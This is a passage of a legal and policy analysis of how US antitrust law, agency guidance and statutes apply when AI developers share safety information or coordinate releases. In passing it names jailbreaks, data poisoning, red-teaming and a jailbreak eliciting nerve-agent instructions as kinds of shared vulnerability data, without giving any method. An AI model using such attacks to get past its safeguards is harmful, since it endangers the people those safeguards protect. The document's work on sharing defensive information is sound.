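A favorable business review letter states the department's intentions on the day it was signed. The department "remains completely free" to bring a case later if it decides the public interest requires one. Felstead notes that in *United States v. Grinnell Corporation*, a federal court refused to treat a "present intention not to take action" as future immunity.

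The department reports that it has never brought a criminal case after saying it did not intend to act, where the applicant had made full disclosure. That record is not a legal promise, but it can reassure an executive. It offers no reassurance to developers who describe a database of security flaws and then start using it to exchange release dates.

The department can withdraw a letter decades after issuing it. On 5 August 2026, less than a month after Kallay invited companies to apply for new letters, it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote their shares. According to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026), the department indicated that the withdrawal might signal closer antitrust scrutiny of the company and its industry.

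A letter also doesn't stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing, and it doesn't reduce treble damages. Foreign authorities can ignore it, although some have issued "comfort letters" of their own. If OpenAI and Anthropic had obtained a business review letter before September 2026, the four *Buist* plaintiffs could still have filed the same complaint.

The letter might still help at trial. In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), the Supreme Court said that good intentions do not save an otherwise unlawful restraint, but that knowing the parties' intent can help a court interpret the facts and predict the consequences. Developers who described their plan to the government and waited for an answer have good evidence that they were not running a secret cartel. They could also show the judge the department's reasoning, but that would help only under the rule of reason.

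The same file can help a plaintiff, because it contains the text of the agreement, the names of the participants and their account of the market, which a plaintiff's lawyer would otherwise have to obtain through litigation. This hardly matters for a vulnerability database, because the companies would be happy to defend the agreement in public. But a file on a coordinated delay would supply the proof of agreement that the *Buist* plaintiffs have so far had to assemble from essays and social media posts.

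### Letters on cyber threats

The closest precedents for sharing AI safety information come from cybersecurity. On 2 October 2000 the Justice Department answered the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for electricity companies. EPRI wanted its members to exchange good security practices and information about particular vulnerabilities in their computer systems. The department said it had no present intention to challenge the plan.

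Members would exchange only information about physical and computer security. They would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation, or share sensitive information about individual companies. The department considered these restrictions sufficient to prevent harm to competition. It added that the program might help competition if it lowered the cost of security and the savings reached customers.

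The department reached a similar result fourteen years later, on 2 October 2014. CyberPoint, a security company, planned to run a platform called TruSTAR on which members could report attacks anonymously and work on solutions together. Members would not share prices, costs or output levels. The letter applied the approach in the two agencies' joint policy statement on cyber threats, issued earlier that year.

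AI developers could copy most of these terms, but the ban on discussing future product innovation would be hard to follow because a warning about an unreleased model reveals part of a developer's plans. An electricity company can report a weakness in its control system without revealing what it will sell next year.

Anonymity is also harder to preserve among frontier developers because there are so few of them. If a database has five members and only one makes a model that can operate a laboratory robot, the other members will know who filed the report about laboratory robots. An independent operator could delay such reports or remove identifying details, but removing too much might make a report useless for fixing the flaw.

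### The letters of 2020

The pandemic letters show how much cooperation the department will accept in an emergency. On 4 April 2020, less than two weeks after the agencies announced their faster procedure, it cleared a plan by five competing medical distributors: McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein. They wanted to work with the Federal Emergency Management Agency and other federal bodies to find and distribute protective equipment and medicines, and would have to discuss where supplies were and who could deliver them. They promised not to use the work to raise prices or reduce output.

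On 23 July 2020 the US Department of Justice cleared a plan by Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GlaxoSmithKline to share information about making monoclonal antibodies, a type of laboratory-made treatment. Nobody knew which treatment would work, and if each company waited for its own results before arranging production, the successful one might not have enough factory space. The companies therefore wanted to compare facilities, capacity and raw materials in advance. They would not share information about the prices of their treatments. The arrangement was tied to the pandemic, so it did not give the companies general permission to plan production together.

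Supporters of an AI waiver can fairly cite these letters as evidence that the department will treat a grave danger to the public as urgent, and will let competitors share even capacity information when they have a good reason. But the companies in these letters were trying to supply customers with more medicines and equipment, while developers who agreed to a delay would be trying to keep a product from customers.

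### How the department changed its mind about IEEE

The department's dealings with IEEE, an engineering association whose technical standards include Wi-Fi, show what can happen to a letter after a change of leadership. A manufacturer that follows a standard may have to use certain patents, so IEEE asks the owners of those patents to promise licenses on reasonable terms. It proposed to define a reasonable rate more fully and to limit the owners' ability to obtain court orders against manufacturers willing to pay.

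On 2 February 2015 the department said it had no present intention to challenge the new policy, which it thought could help competition by making licenses easier to agree on. Patent owners objected that the policy pushed down their royalties. By 2020 officials more sympathetic to them led the department, and on 10 September Makan Delrahim, then head of the Antitrust Division, sent IEEE a supplement to its 2015 letter. He wrote that people had wrongly cited that letter as an endorsement of the policy, and that parts of its analysis were out of date. In 2021, under another administration, the department reclassified his supplement as an advocacy document rather than a business review letter.

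The department never sued IEEE over the policy. But IEEE had asked permission first and received a favorable answer, and within six years the department said that answer no longer reflected its thinking, then demoted that correction as well. Developers writing common safety standards could have the same experience, since their standards will also favor some companies over others and the companies that lose out will lobby the next administration.

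### Has an AI developer asked?

Felstead wrote in 2025 that no frontier developer had requested a business review. He suggested that developers might fear that the department would decline to state its enforcement intentions, which would leave them more uncertain and might attract an investigation. As of early December 2026, no later request by a developer or the Frontier Model Forum appears to have been reported. One could still be pending, because the department opens its file to the public only when it answers.

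The lack of requests before July 2026 means little, because the program was inactive. The lack of requests since then is harder to explain, at least for the work that developers say their lawyers will not allow. Preparing a request takes time, and the disclosure is burdensome. But a company that tells Congress it cannot discuss stolen models with its competitors would have a stronger case if it had first asked the Justice Department about a specific plan.

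In September 2026 a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The official did not offer clearance, but the remark suggests that nobody had yet given the agencies enough detail to judge. A request for a letter would have to supply that detail.

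Other statements were less encouraging. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" without companies breaking the rules on information-sharing and collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the companies' bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out.

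These remarks are consistent, because Ferguson and the administration were responding to requests for an exemption that would permit a slowdown, while the official who wanted to hear more was talking about collaborations in general. An applicant should also expect the officials in charge to change. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward began directly overseeing the Antitrust Division in late June, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*, and Morrison Foerster described the division's leadership as in flux.

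### Two requests compared

Suppose five developers want a nonprofit to run a shared database of ways to make their models misbehave. Each entry will describe a flaw in a model already on sale, how serious it is and how to fix it. Any developer can join for a modest fee, and each company will decide for itself what to do about an entry.

Suppose the same five also want to agree that for six months none of them will release a model above a certain level of hacking ability, with an outside auditor checking that they comply. The table shows how an official working through the department's list would see each plan.

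| What the official would want to know | Shared vulnerability database | Coordinated delay |
|---|---|---|
| What will the companies exchange or promise? | Descriptions of flaws and fixes | A promise to hold back a class of products |
| Will they compete less? | No, if each decides alone how to respond | Yes, for six months, in the products customers may want most |
| What safeguards are possible? | Bans on sharing prices, launch dates and training plans | An end date and an auditor, which leave the restriction in place |
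| How do customers benefit? | Safer products, sooner | Possibly safer products, later |
| What is the closest precedent? | The EPRI and TruSTAR letters | Nothing close; the 2020 letters helped companies increase supply |
| What is the likely answer? | No present intention to challenge | A refusal to state an intention, or a warning that the department will sue |

The department could clear the database largely by repeating what it told EPRI. The companies would be sharing technical information that improves their products, and the bans would keep out the information most useful to a cartel. The official would still have reason to worry about the size of the group. Five frontier developers may supply most of the market, and excluding startups from the database could leave them selling less secure models. Open membership would address much of that concern.

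The developers could lose their clearance by asking for too much. If they added a rule that nobody may release a model until the group has fixed every serious entry, the database would become a way to delay releases. They should put any such rule in a separate request, so that the department can approve the database without ruling on the delay.

EPRI's members could promise not to discuss prices and still share everything they needed to, but no safeguard can remove the antitrust concern from the delay, because the plan is to restrict output. To clear it, the department would have to accept that the safety benefit justified less competition, even though the Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument from the engineers in 1978. It would also have to judge whether the models were dangerous enough to need six more months, which antitrust lawyers are poorly placed to do.

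Even if an official said the department did not intend to prosecute, subscribers could still sue and use the published request as evidence.

Amodei's request for permission to hold "certain kinds of safety conversations" falls between the two plans. The phrase is too vague for the department, which asks applicants to specify the type, timeliness and detail of the information they will exchange. The department could probably clear talks about dangerous incidents and test methods if the companies submitted an agenda, listed the subjects they would avoid and kept a record. The agenda would have to exclude any discussion of how long everyone should wait before the next release.

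## General agency guidance and safety zones

The developers could also rely on general guidance for their talks, which covers a class of conduct rather than one company's plan. A company decides for itself whether its plan fits the guidance and, if it does, goes ahead without applying. If a fifth developer joins a shared database a year later, the guidance covers that developer on the same terms as the founders.

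But guidance gives less certainty about any one plan. No official has looked at the facts, so a company that misjudges its market share or misreads a condition bears the consequences. The U.S. Department of Justice calls even safety zones "not preclusive", so the agencies can still challenge conduct inside one.

### The safety zones of 2000

For 24 years the main guidance on cooperation between competitors was the Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000). It contained a general safety zone for companies in any industry and a separate one for joint research.

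Under the general zone, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration, "absent extraordinary circumstances", if the collaboration and its participants together held no more than 20% of each market it might affect. If two companies with 6% each formed a collaboration that separately held 3%, their total was 15% and they were inside the zone. Adding a third company with 6% would bring the total to 21%, which is outside the zone. The agencies counted all the participants' sales because partners in one project may also compete less outside it.

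Under the research zone, the agencies counted rival research efforts instead of sales. The zone covered innovation markets, where companies compete to develop something rather than to sell it. The agencies would not object to a joint project's effect on that competition if at least three other independent research efforts had the specialized assets for the work and a reason to pursue research that was a close substitute for the project's. They judged this by factors such as funding, skilled staff, timing and the ability to bring a result to market. They could still object to the project's effect on prices or sales.

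Neither zone covered per se illegal agreements, agreements that the agencies would challenge without a detailed market analysis, or collaborations that they would treat as mergers. The guidelines also did not address harm to competitors outside a collaboration or harm from standard setting, though the agencies warned that they might still bring cases over either. A group writing a common safety standard would therefore have found no guidance there on its main legal risk, that the standard keeps startups out.

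An agreement outside both safety zones was not automatically illegal. The agencies would examine it individually, and they viewed arrangements more favorably if they were short-term or kept sensitive information with an independent third party. An outside testing laboratory would have been well suited to that role.

A coordinated delay would be hard to justify under the agencies' general guidance. The agencies gave no credit for benefits "premised on the notion that competition itself is unreasonable", or for savings that came from an anticompetitive cut in output. They also gave less weight to benefits that would arrive late, because these are harder to predict. The main benefit of a delay would be avoiding a disaster that might never have happened.

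### Five developers and two tests

Suppose five developers sell all the frontier models. A has 30% of sales, B has 28%, C has 20%, D has 12% and E has 10%. Each also runs its own frontier research. The table applies the two tests to some of the groups they might form, assuming the joint project has no sales of its own.

| Group | Combined share | Other research efforts | General zone | Research zone |
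|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 22% | 3 | Outside | Inside |
| C and E | 30% | 3 | Outside | Inside |
| A and B | 58% | 3 | Outside | Inside |
| C, D and E | 42% | 2 | Outside | Outside |
| A, B and C | 78% | 2 | Outside | Outside |
| All five | 100% | 0 | Outside | Outside |

No pair of developers qualifies for the general zone, because even the two smallest have a combined share of 22%. All ten possible pairs qualify for the research zone, but none of the ten possible trios do, because a trio leaves only two competitors outside the collaboration. The two largest developers could therefore do safety research together inside the research zone, while the three smallest could not, even though their combined share is smaller.

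In such a small industry, one firm's exit from research can also end other firms' protection under the research test. Suppose E runs short of computing power and gives up frontier research but keeps selling its existing models. A and B now leave only C and D as independent researchers, so they fall outside the zone even though their project hasn't changed. All six pairs that don't include E lose their protection this way.

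The general test has a different weakness: its result depends on how one defines the market. Suppose the frontier models account for only half the sales in a wider market that includes cheaper, less capable ones. Each developer's share halves, and six of the ten pairs now hold 20% or less. A and E, for example, have exactly 20%. But the guidelines required a group to pass in every market that its work might affect, so the developers could not just choose the wider one. If an official decided that frontier models were a separate market, all six pairs would again fall outside the safety zone.

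Agencies can also learn little about an unreleased model from shares of current sales. In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the agencies that shares are hard to measure in the early stages of a new technology, according to MLex's *DOJ, FTC should place safe harbors in US collaboration guidelines* (2026).

Even with a better measure of market share, a share threshold would still protect companies that are too small to hurt competition. Safety coordination is most useful when it includes the companies with the most capable models, which will often be the largest. Each developer that joins a vulnerability database makes it more complete but also adds to the members' combined share, which takes them further outside the safety zone.

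### Why the agencies withdrew the guidelines

The FTC announced that its commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the guidelines in December 2024, and the Justice Department withdrew them at the same time. The agencies gave their reasons in a one-page statement, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*. They wrote that the courts had decided many important cases since 2000, and that the guidelines relied on older policy statements no longer in force and used outdated analytical methods. They also objected that the guidelines did not address artificial intelligence or pricing algorithms, and that the safety zones risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes". The agencies offered no replacement and encouraged companies to read the statutes and case law.

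Commissioner Melissa Holyoak thought this left businesses "grasping in the dark". Holyoak wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that the advice to read the case law assumed every business had "antitrust lawyers on speed dial", and that if that advice were good enough, the FTC would not need to publish any guidance at all. Andrew Ferguson, who was not yet the FTC's chair, objected to the timing. Ferguson argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the agencies should revisit their guidance now and then, but not 40 days before a new president took office.

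Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, countered that the FTC was failing in its duties as long as it left up flawed guidance that businesses might mistakenly rely on. He wrote that he looked forward to working with the next administration on new guidance.

The complaint about the statutes has a fairly good answer. *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*, from the research group International Center for Law & Economics, points out that a safety zone only tells the public where the agencies will spend their time, which the antitrust laws neither require nor prohibit. The agencies listed the Supreme Court's decision in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) among the cases that the guidelines did not reflect. The comments reply that *Alston* confirmed the rule of reason as the test for most agreements between competitors, and that because this test is slow,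 expensive and hard to predict, a shortcut for small companies is worth more than before.

Bedoya's worry about mistaken reliance is harder to dismiss, since a safety zone does not bind private plaintiffs.

The withdrawal probably hurt the largest AI developers less than other companies. In the example, none of them could have used the general zone anyway, though pairs of them lost access to the research zone. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, argued in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that the uncertainty hurts small companies most. It noted that large technology companies have often kept collaborating without the guidelines because they can pay lawyers to study each project, while a startup may have to drop the idea.

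### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission did not withdraw their 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. In a footnote to the withdrawal, they repeated the statement's main conclusion, that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". They said this was because the sharing has a valuable purpose and the information is very technical.

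A company that receives a list of internet addresses used in an attack can use it to block them, but not to work out what a competitor will charge next year. The size of the companies hardly matters, because such a list would be no more useful to a cartel of large companies than to one of small companies. This reasoning therefore fits frontier AI much better than a market-share threshold does. It is still only enforcement policy, unlike the 2015 cybersecurity statute.

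Several commenters in 2026 thought the statement needed updating for AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a research group that favors free markets, wrote that the statement concentrates on items such as threat signatures and IP addresses, whereas a list from the Frontier Model Forum includes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data). Andreessen Horowitz added methods that make a model leak its training data, patterns of misuse, and evidence of how well particular countermeasures work.

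The two reasons from 2014 apply much better to some of this information than to the rest. A jailbreak that works on models already on sale is as technical as a computer virus, and developers share it for the same defensive purpose. The signs of a distillation campaign are equally technical, but developers share them partly to stop someone from selling a cheaper copy. An official might therefore want to know who the suspected copiers are and what the developers plan to do about them.

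Evidence about countermeasures is more sensitive. Customers may choose a model because it is safer, so a developer that learns it is well ahead of its competitors on safety has less reason to keep improving. When developers discuss how good a model's test results must be before anyone releases it, they are discussing business decisions, which the 2014 reasoning does not cover.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted protection to extend beyond security to problems such as hallucinations, where a model states falsehoods, and drift, where its behavior changes over time. These problems may not involve an attacker. Reliability is also one of the main things AI companies sell, so developers who discuss it are exchanging information about the quality of their products. That may well be good for customers, but the agencies would need a new argument to show it. The institute recommended that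 the agencies study where safety and security overlap.

### The inquiry of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 the agencies, under new leadership, opened a joint inquiry into whether and how to replace the guidelines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*, they asked which topics needed guidance, such as joint licensing and conditional dealing with competitors, and which new technologies and business models needed it, such as pricing algorithms, data sharing and collaborations over labor. They also asked what legal, economic or technological developments they should take into account. Their examples did not include AI safety.

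The officials in charge sounded eager to act. Assefi, at the Antitrust Division, called a replacement "key to promoting certainty". Ferguson said the previous administration had withdrawn the old guidance "entirely out of spite and resentment", which ignores the reasons that administration gave. The agencies set a 24 April deadline for comments, though some groups filed in May.

Commenters raised AI safety themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics cited an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, but were unsure how much the law let them share. The center argued that most of the harm from uncertainty lies in projects that companies narrow or never start. Its example fits only the first kind, since the three companies did start sharing information.

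Most commenters who addressed AI wanted some kind of safety zone, but they disagreed about whether it should depend on who the companies are or on what they do together. The table shows how four of the proposals would apply if all five invented developers wanted to build and run common safety tests.

| Commenter | Who would qualify | All five developers testing together |
|---|---|---|
| International Center for Law & Economics | Groups with up to 20% of the market, or 25% for research | Outside |
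| Abbott | Any group whose work stays within research, testing or technical and safety standards | Inside |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Any group working on AI safety or security, with limits on what it may agree | Inside |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Groups doing listed kinds of technical work, unless they have market power in a highly concentrated industry | Outside |

The center took its 25% figure from European rules. That limit would cover joint research by D and E, with their 22%. The center also proposed a two-year grace period, again on the European model, so that a project would not lose its protection as soon as its success pushed its members over the limit. It asked for a separate safe harbour for sharing information about cyber threats.

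Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, argued in *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) against using market share as a guide, because snapshots of it are misleading in an industry that changes so quickly. He proposed that the agencies say they ordinarily won't challenge standards work with "objective technical and safety goals", such as common testing methods, red-teaming protocols (rules for staging attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) and shared categories for reporting incidents. A group would lose protection if it agreed on prices or output, shut out competitors without a technical or investment-based reason, or exchanged sensitive information that the project did not need.

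The Competitive Enterprise Institute quoted Abbott's exclusions with approval. It wanted the agencies to consult cybersecurity and technical bodies on the details, and hoped voluntary cooperation would reduce the need for "heavy-handed regulation".

Andreessen Horowitz also wanted zones for model evaluation and for information about misuse, but not for powerful companies in concentrated industries. It suggested that the agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. For the five developers, the index is 900 + 784 + 400 + 144 + 100 = 2,328. The 2023 merger guidelines, which the firm cited, treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so a project that included all five would be outside the zone. The firm has an interest in this result, because the startups it invests in would get legal comfort that their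 largest competitors would not.

Andreessen Horowitz also has a reasonable argument that companies with the whole market between them could write the tests everyone else must pass to suit themselves. But a zone that shuts out the largest developers would not protect tests of the models that cause the most concern. The firm's comment lists features that make shared evaluation good for competition: open or nondiscriminatory access, a neutral administrator, and results limited to technical findings. The agencies could make these the conditions of a zone like Abbott's and let in large developers that met them. The firm itself would still leave such companies to the ordinary rule of reason, which it did not want the agencies to make any stricter for them.

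Other comments dealt with research in general. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, proposed a revised research zone and a new safe harbour for early-stage and complementary collaborations. MLex reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for an explicit safe harbour in innovation markets, including AI. The American Antitrust Institute was more cautious, urging the agencies to keep the key themes of the old guidelines and update them if they issued new ones.

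None of the four proposals in the table would protect a coordinated delay. Abbott excluded bare agreements on output, and the International Center for Law & Economics kept the old exclusion for per se illegal agreements. Andreessen Horowitz wanted exchanges of future output and innovation plans to remain "highly suspect". That treatment could also apply to a safety warning about an unreleased model if the warning disclosed too much.

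### The Chamber of Commerce panels

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American business, twice asked a panel of antitrust experts about these issues in 2026. The panel includes former senior officials from both agencies whose service spans seven administrations.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) records experts' answers to a July question about what new guidelines should address. Several put the return of safety zones first. One wanted "bright lines to cite" when advising clients. Another thought general standards for information sharing would be enough, without fixed rules on the number of competitors or the age of the data. A third asked the agencies to revive a withdrawn statement on information exchanges in health care, which lawyers in many other industries had relied on for nearly three decades. That expert had found it more useful than the 2000 guidelines,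 which they called "murkier" on the subject. The statement evidently reassured companies well outside health care, so guidance on AI need not wait for a complete set of new guidelines.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether competing AI companies need special protection if they agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most respondents preferred guidance to an exemption. One thought a standard-setting organization might handle the safety problem under existing law. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not make it safe on their own. A third cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

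These answers are useful as informed opinion but not as a poll. The Chamber wrote the questions and gave no count of the replies. It also offered only two positions, that no exemption was needed or that "an exemption or guidance" was. Neither fitted an expert who wanted guidance but opposed an exemption, as at least one pointed out.

Preferring guidance also leaves most of the November question unanswered. Guidance could clear the discussions and tests that might come before a slowdown, but an expert who chose it over an exemption was in practice leaving the slowdown itself to the courts.

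In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the agencies were still working on the new guidelines, and the agencies do not appear to have published any as of early December 2026. The closest general guidance for a developer that wants to share safety information is the 2014 statement, which the agencies wrote with computer networks in mind.

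## Statutes that reduce liability for research, standards and cyber information

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (the Research Act) and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can partly protect developers from private plaintiffs and states, which agency guidance cannot do. A company can use either statute without an official's approval. But Congress wrote both with other industries in mind, so developers have to work out how much of their safety work the wording covers.

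### Joint ventures under the Research Act

Congress passed the Research Act in 1984 to cover joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Its original supporters argued that fear of litigation was holding back American technology, and Felstead thinks safety advocates can now make a similar argument about AI.

The current text of U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2019) defines a "joint venture" as any group of activities that two or more parties undertake for certain purposes, so the parties don't have to form a new company. These purposes include experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, the production of a product or service, and "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". Felstead thinks the definition would probably cover developers who designed red-teaming protocols together or exchanged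 benchmarks for model robustness.

Under federal and similar state antitrust laws, the act guarantees the rule of reason to any company "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture". The company doesn't have to notify the government to qualify.

To qualify for the limit on damages, a venture must send the Justice Department and the FTC its members' names and a description of its nature and objectives within 90 days of signing a written agreement. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register. The limit takes effect on publication, or after the 30 days if neither agency has published. The venture must also report any change in membership within 90 days. A venture that makes a product must meet extra conditions, including having its main production facilities in the United States.

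Filing a notice is much easier than obtaining a business review letter. The agencies do not judge the plan, so developers can start work on the day they sign, and a later administration has no favorable opinion to withdraw. The papers developers file, apart from the published summary, are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. In court, the fact that they filed can be used only to show that they qualify for the damages limit. The agencies can still investigate the venture and ask a court to stop it.

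Just Security objects that formal contracts often do not suit fast-moving AI research, so the notice procedure "will generally not be available". The objection is fair for a researcher who finds a flaw and wants to tell another company within hours. It is weaker for companies that expect to share such information regularly, because they could sign one general agreement in advance to cover years of exchanges, much as the Frontier Model Forum's members did in 2025. A startup outside the agreement would still have to join first.

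### What the Research Act excludes

Congress left several activities out of the definition of a joint venture, including:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, prices, marketing or distribution that the venture does not reasonably need
- dividing a market between competitors
- restricting what a member sells or provides to others
- restricting what a member produces outside the venture
- restricting a member's other research, unless the venture reasonably needs this to protect confidential information or its own results

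The rule on information leaves some room for judgment. If other members could infer a launch date from a safety warning, the developers can argue that those members needed to know about the flaw.

The last three exclusions cover coordinated delay. Developers who agree to delay a model's release restrict what they provide, and those who agree to stop training restrict both their production and their research. Developers can still stop work on a model they are building together, because the exclusions do not prevent a venture from limiting its own production.

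### What a notice is worth

Suppose five developers set up a joint testing venture, and a court later finds that it harmed competition. Their 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month for six months, or $1.2 billion in total. The court decides that a tenth of this, $120 million, was an overcharge. Treble damages would be $360 million. The table shows how much of the $240 million difference a notice would save the developers.

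| Situation | Legal test | Damages before interest and fees |
|---|---|---|
| The notice took effect before the subscribers sued | Rule of reason | $120 million |
| The developers never filed a notice | Rule of reason | $360 million |
| The subscribers sued before the notice took effect | Rule of reason | $360 million |
| The notice was valid, but the overcharge came from an agreement to delay releases | Probably per se illegal | $360 million |

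With a valid notice, the developers would also normally owe interest from the date of the first provable injury, which adds about $15 million at an assumed 4% a year for three years. They would pay the subscribers' reasonable legal fees too. If the developers won, they could recover their own fees only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or brought in bad faith. The damages limit also applies to suits by state attorneys general and to claims under state antitrust law.

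Developers have good reason to file on the day they sign rather than wait until day 90. Under the act's wording, protection depends on when the plaintiff sues, and the *Buist* plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay appeared. Even if the four companies had signed a research agreement and filed a notice on the day of the essay, the notice might not have taken effect before the suit.

### Standards bodies and their members

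The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the Research Act to bodies that write voluntary standards. To qualify, a body must use open procedures with a balance of interests, due process, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. Courts then judge its standards work under the rule of reason. If the body files a notice within 90 days of starting work on a standard, the damages limit also applies.

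The 2004 law gives neither protection to the companies that help write the standard. Its definition of a standards body excludes the parties taking part in it. The law also preserves full liability for participants who do not work full-time for the body and whose business is likely to benefit directly from its work.

An Anthropic engineer on a committee of IEEE, the engineering association, would probably fit that description. If the committee wrote a safety test that unlawfully shut out startups, IEEE could limit its liability to actual damages while Anthropic faced treble damages. The Frontier Model Forum would have trouble qualifying even as a standards body, because a group of only large technology companies can hardly claim a balance of interests.

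The list of excluded activities is shorter for standards bodies than for joint ventures. It covers price agreements, market division and unnecessary exchanges of commercial information, but not limits on output. A standards body could therefore argue for protection if it wrote a standard under which developers hold back a model until it passes a test. Developers who agreed to follow the standard could not make that argument for themselves. Felstead asks whether the shared auditor in a pausing scheme might count as a standards body. The auditor would need the same open procedures, and even then the 2004 law would protect only the auditor.

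### The exemption for cyber threats

The 2015 act exempts exchanges of a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" between private companies. An indicator is information that identifies or describes a threat, such as a security flaw or a method of getting past a security control. The exemption also covers companies that help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. Companies don't need a contract or a notice, so a researcher who finds a flaw can tell a competitor at once.

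In each case the aim must be to protect an information system or the information on it. If two developers exchange a list of internet addresses used in an attack and then discuss subscription prices, the exemption covers only the list. Under section 1507(e) of title 6 of the U.S. Code, the act does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolization or boycotts. It also does not permit exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

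The exemption covers state antitrust laws to the extent they are consistent with the federal ones. The act also overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it authorizes. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' work, called this override critical to companies that want to share without fear of "costly, crippling litigation". Companies must still follow the act's other rules, as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) points out. For example, they must remove personal information they know is not directly related to a threat.

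### Is the 2015 act in force?

The act was in force in early December 2026 but will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Section 2011 of the stopgap spending bill sets the current expiry date; the text is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The President signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

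The act has lapsed twice. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). That extension ran until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2025). The act expired again that day, and the President signed another renewal on 3 February (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026).

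During a lapse, the antitrust protection does not cover new exchanges, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warned. The act still protects what companies shared before it expired. The February renewal applied retroactively to September 2025, according to the law firm note *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but companies that kept sharing during the gaps could not have known that Congress would do this.

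A long renewal is uncertain. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version has no such provision (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee on homeland security, insists that any long renewal include a free speech provision (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). He objects to the federal cybersecurity agency's past practices, not to the antitrust exemption. No renewal had been reported by early December.

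The Research Act has no expiry date. If the 2015 act lapses again, developers who have put their exchanges under a written agreement and filed a notice would still be judged under the rule of reason and face only single damages for whatever counts as joint research.

### Four kinds of safety work

No court has applied either statute to safety coordination between AI developers, so the table gives the likeliest reading of the wording.

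| Safety work | Research Act | 2015 act |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model evaluation | Covers it, if the developers have a contract | Covers only tests for threats to computer systems |
| Sharing jailbreaks | Probably covers it as an exchange of research information, with a contract | Depends on what the jailbreak threatens |
| Sharing evidence of model copying | Covers research on detection; doubtful for lists of suspects | Arguable if the copier gained access by deception |
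| Coordinated delay | Excludes it | Does not cover it |

Joint evaluation fits the Research Act well because it consists of experiments and testing. The protection stops if the partners also promise to withhold any model that fails. The 2015 act is much less useful. Developers could rely on it when they test whether an outsider can break into a model's servers, but not when they test whether the model deceives its users, because that has nothing to do with the security of a computer system.

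Jailbreaks are harder to classify under the 2015 act. A jailbreak that makes a model reveal another customer's files threatens information on a computer system, so a warning about it fits the exemption. A jailbreak that persuades the model to explain how to make a nerve agent also defeats a safeguard, but it endangers people and leaves the developer's computers unharmed. A plaintiff could argue that such a safeguard is not a security control.

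This distinction helps explain why specialists disagree about the act. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act's existing language could cover relevant research shared between developers, while Just Security says the act does not cover current AI risks. Just Security is right about the nerve agent jailbreak but too pessimistic about the one involving stolen files.

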